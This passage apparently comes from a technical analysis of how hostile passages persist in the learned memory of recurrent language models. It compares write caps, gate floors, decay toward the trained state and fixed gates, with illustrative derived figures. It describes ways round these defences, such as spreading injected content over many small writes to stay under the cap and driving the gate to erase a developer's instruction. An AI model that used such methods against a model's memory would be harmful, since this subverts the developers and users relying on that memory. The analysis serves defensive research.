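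These results don't establish that the cap protects the memory from outliers. On the version with synthetic noise at 8,000 tokens, Yaad found 94.4 per cent of needles, while Moneta, whose cubic loss reacts more strongly to large errors, found 98.8 per cent. Behrouz and colleagues say in their post for a general audience that Yaad is more robust on messy data, but no reported experiment inserts outliers or hostile text and measures the effect.

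Yaad's cap also varies with the input, because the model computes δ from the current token. Text that raises δ raises the cap. When Behrouz and colleagues made δ independent of the input, the average score on their language tasks fell from 53.98 to 52.19, below the 53.04 they got after removing the ℓ₁ part, which does the capping. They give no margin of error, so the gaps may partly be chance, but the flexible cap seems to help performance more than a fixed one.

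In Yaad's two-layer memory, a fixed δ would cap the error signal, but the change in each weight also depends on the other weights, so a guaranteed maximum still requires gradient clipping and a limit on θ.

In a matrix memory with a fixed cap, shrinking a write shortens its persistence only logarithmically. At α = 0.001, a write cut to a tenth of its size fades to a given level about 2,300 tokens sooner, and one cut to a hundredth fades about 4,600 tokens sooner (derived here).

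An attacker who works in small steps can avoid the cap. In the earlier comparison of one surprising token with 100 gradual steps, a cap at δ = 0.2 cuts the single token's effect from 0.1 to 0.02. It does not change the gradual attack, whose errors never exceed 0.11. The gradual attack is then 45 times as effective as the single token, up from nine times. The cap does slow plain repetition, which takes 41 tokens instead of 16 to move the answer from 0 to 0.8 (derived here).

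The cap also slows corrections. If the memory has learned a false value, the true value causes a large error, and the cap limits the resulting write. Two copies that are both far above the true value move down by the same amount, so overwriting no longer brings them together and only the gate does (derived here).

Another loss in the Miras paper is meant to make the memory robust to small shifts in the value it stores. It trains the memory against the worst shift of size up to Δ (unrelated to Mamba-2's Δ), which adds Δ to the error behind every write. With Δ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 produces a write three times as large as it would without this change (derived here). Robustness to noisy values is therefore not the same as resistance to drift, and this loss would increase the influence of gradual manipulation.

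### Decay towards the trained state

Ordinary decay pulls the memory towards zero and so erases M₀, in the Miras models as in Titans. Replacing ‖M‖² in the penalty with ‖M − M₀‖² changes the destination. In the form used for Titans, the rule becomes

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + αₜM₀ + Sₜ

Subtracting M₀ from both sides gives

Mₜ − M₀ = (1 − αₜ)(Mₜ₋₁ − M₀) + Sₜ

The gate now shrinks the memory's difference from its trained state, M₀. All the retention calculations still apply, but the memory now decays towards M₀ instead of towards zero. An input that drives the gate to 1 restores M₀, apart from that token's own write, so it can no longer remove the trained defaults. It can still erase the user's name or a developer's instruction from the current conversation (derived here).

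This change also helps when the model normalises what it reads, because M₀ keeps its full strength while the passage fades. If M₀ supplies the other component of the output in the earlier normalisation example, the passage loses 37 per cent of its effect in one half-life even when the memory stores nothing new. Under ordinary decay, it would lose none in that case (both derived here).

This change requires only one fixed copy of M₀, which all users can share, and one extra addition at each update. It makes no difference in Mamba-2, because the memory there starts at zero. It also doesn't set a floor on restoration, because a gate at 0 restores nothing.

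In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a method used there, penalises moving weights away from the values learned on earlier tasks, most strongly for the weights that mattered most to those tasks. A memory could likewise return to M₀ faster in some weights than in others. But elastic weight consolidation is meant to preserve skills, so its success in continual learning would not show that a memory recovers from hostile text. A rule that returns some weights faster would need its own paired-run test.

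### Gates that ignore the input

RetNet uses the same gate value for every token:

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

A hostile passage can't slow its own forgetting or speed up the forgetting of anything else. An evaluator can read each head's half-life from the model's settings, and the longest one is the worst case for that layer. If α is above zero, the rule also has a floor. The text still determines what is written to memory, and later text still has an advantage over earlier text.

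This makes the memory less selective, because it has to forget a name and a line of filler at the same rate. In the comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, RetNet with 1.3 billion parameters had a worse perplexity on Wikipedia text than Mamba-2 (19.08 against 16.56). However, the two models differ in more than the gate, and RetNet with 760 million parameters did better than Mamba-2 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

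Using several fixed rates recovers some flexibility, because some heads can forget within a few tokens while others hold content for thousands. Cao shows that a fixed spread of rates wastes capacity early in a text, when there is no distant content yet for the slow channels to store. If the timescales are spaced in equal ratios from one token to 10,000, only half of the channels are useful at token 100.

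In the looped models, fixed decay helped recovery but not recall. Only one of the models Kavuncu and Hafez tested was among the best at both continuing the computation and recalling earlier rows. It left the main state undecayed and added a separate memory with an input-dependent forget gate. This suggests using different parts of a model for stability and recall, although the result comes from a small artificial task.

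A compromise is to let the input move the gate only within a fixed range:

αₜ = α_min + (α_max − α_min)σ(zₜ)

where zₜ is a number computed from the token and σ is the sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. With a range from 0.0001 to 0.01, no text can push the half-life above 6,930 tokens or below 69. An attacker who wants to erase 90 per cent of an instruction needs about 230 tokens, whereas an unrestricted gate could do it in one. The model also loses the ability to clear its memory at once when the subject changes (derived here, with illustrative limits).

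### One passage under four rules

This comparison uses a matrix memory and illustrative settings. An inserted passage contains one very surprising token, which the memory stores with a write 20 times the ordinary size. On the text that follows, the trained gate stays at 0.00001, and no later token uses a similar key. The floor on the gate is 0.0001, and the cap on writes is twice the ordinary size. The table gives the strength of the passage's write relative to an ordinary new write (derived here).

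| Rule | After 5,000 tokens | After 50,000 tokens | Tokens until strength falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0 | 12.1 | 300,000 |
| Floor | 12.1 | 0.13 | 30,000 |
| Cap | 1.9 | 1.2 | 69,300 |
| Floor and cap | 1.2 | 0.013 | 6,930 |

The cap limits drift more at first, and the floor limits it more after about 25,600 tokens. The cap therefore matters more for an agent that could make a payment soon after reading a web page, while the floor matters more for a memory that a service saves and reuses for months.

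The cap's benefit disappears if the attacker spreads the same content over 100 writes of 0.2 each. None of these writes reaches the cap, so the cap alone gives the same result as the original rule. The two changes together give the same result as the floor alone, which is 30,000 tokens instead of 6,930. The token count also restarts whenever the model repeats the claim in its own output.

The floor also makes an instruction stored in an ordinary write fade faster. After 50,000 tokens, 61 per cent of the instruction remains under the original rule and 0.7 per cent under the floor. If the passage arrives 5,000 tokens after the instruction, that gap alone gives the passage an advantage of 1.65 times under the floor, compared with 1.05 times under the original rule. A developer using the floor would have to repeat the instruction about every 6,930 tokens to keep the latest copy at or above half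 strength, or store the instruction outside the memory.
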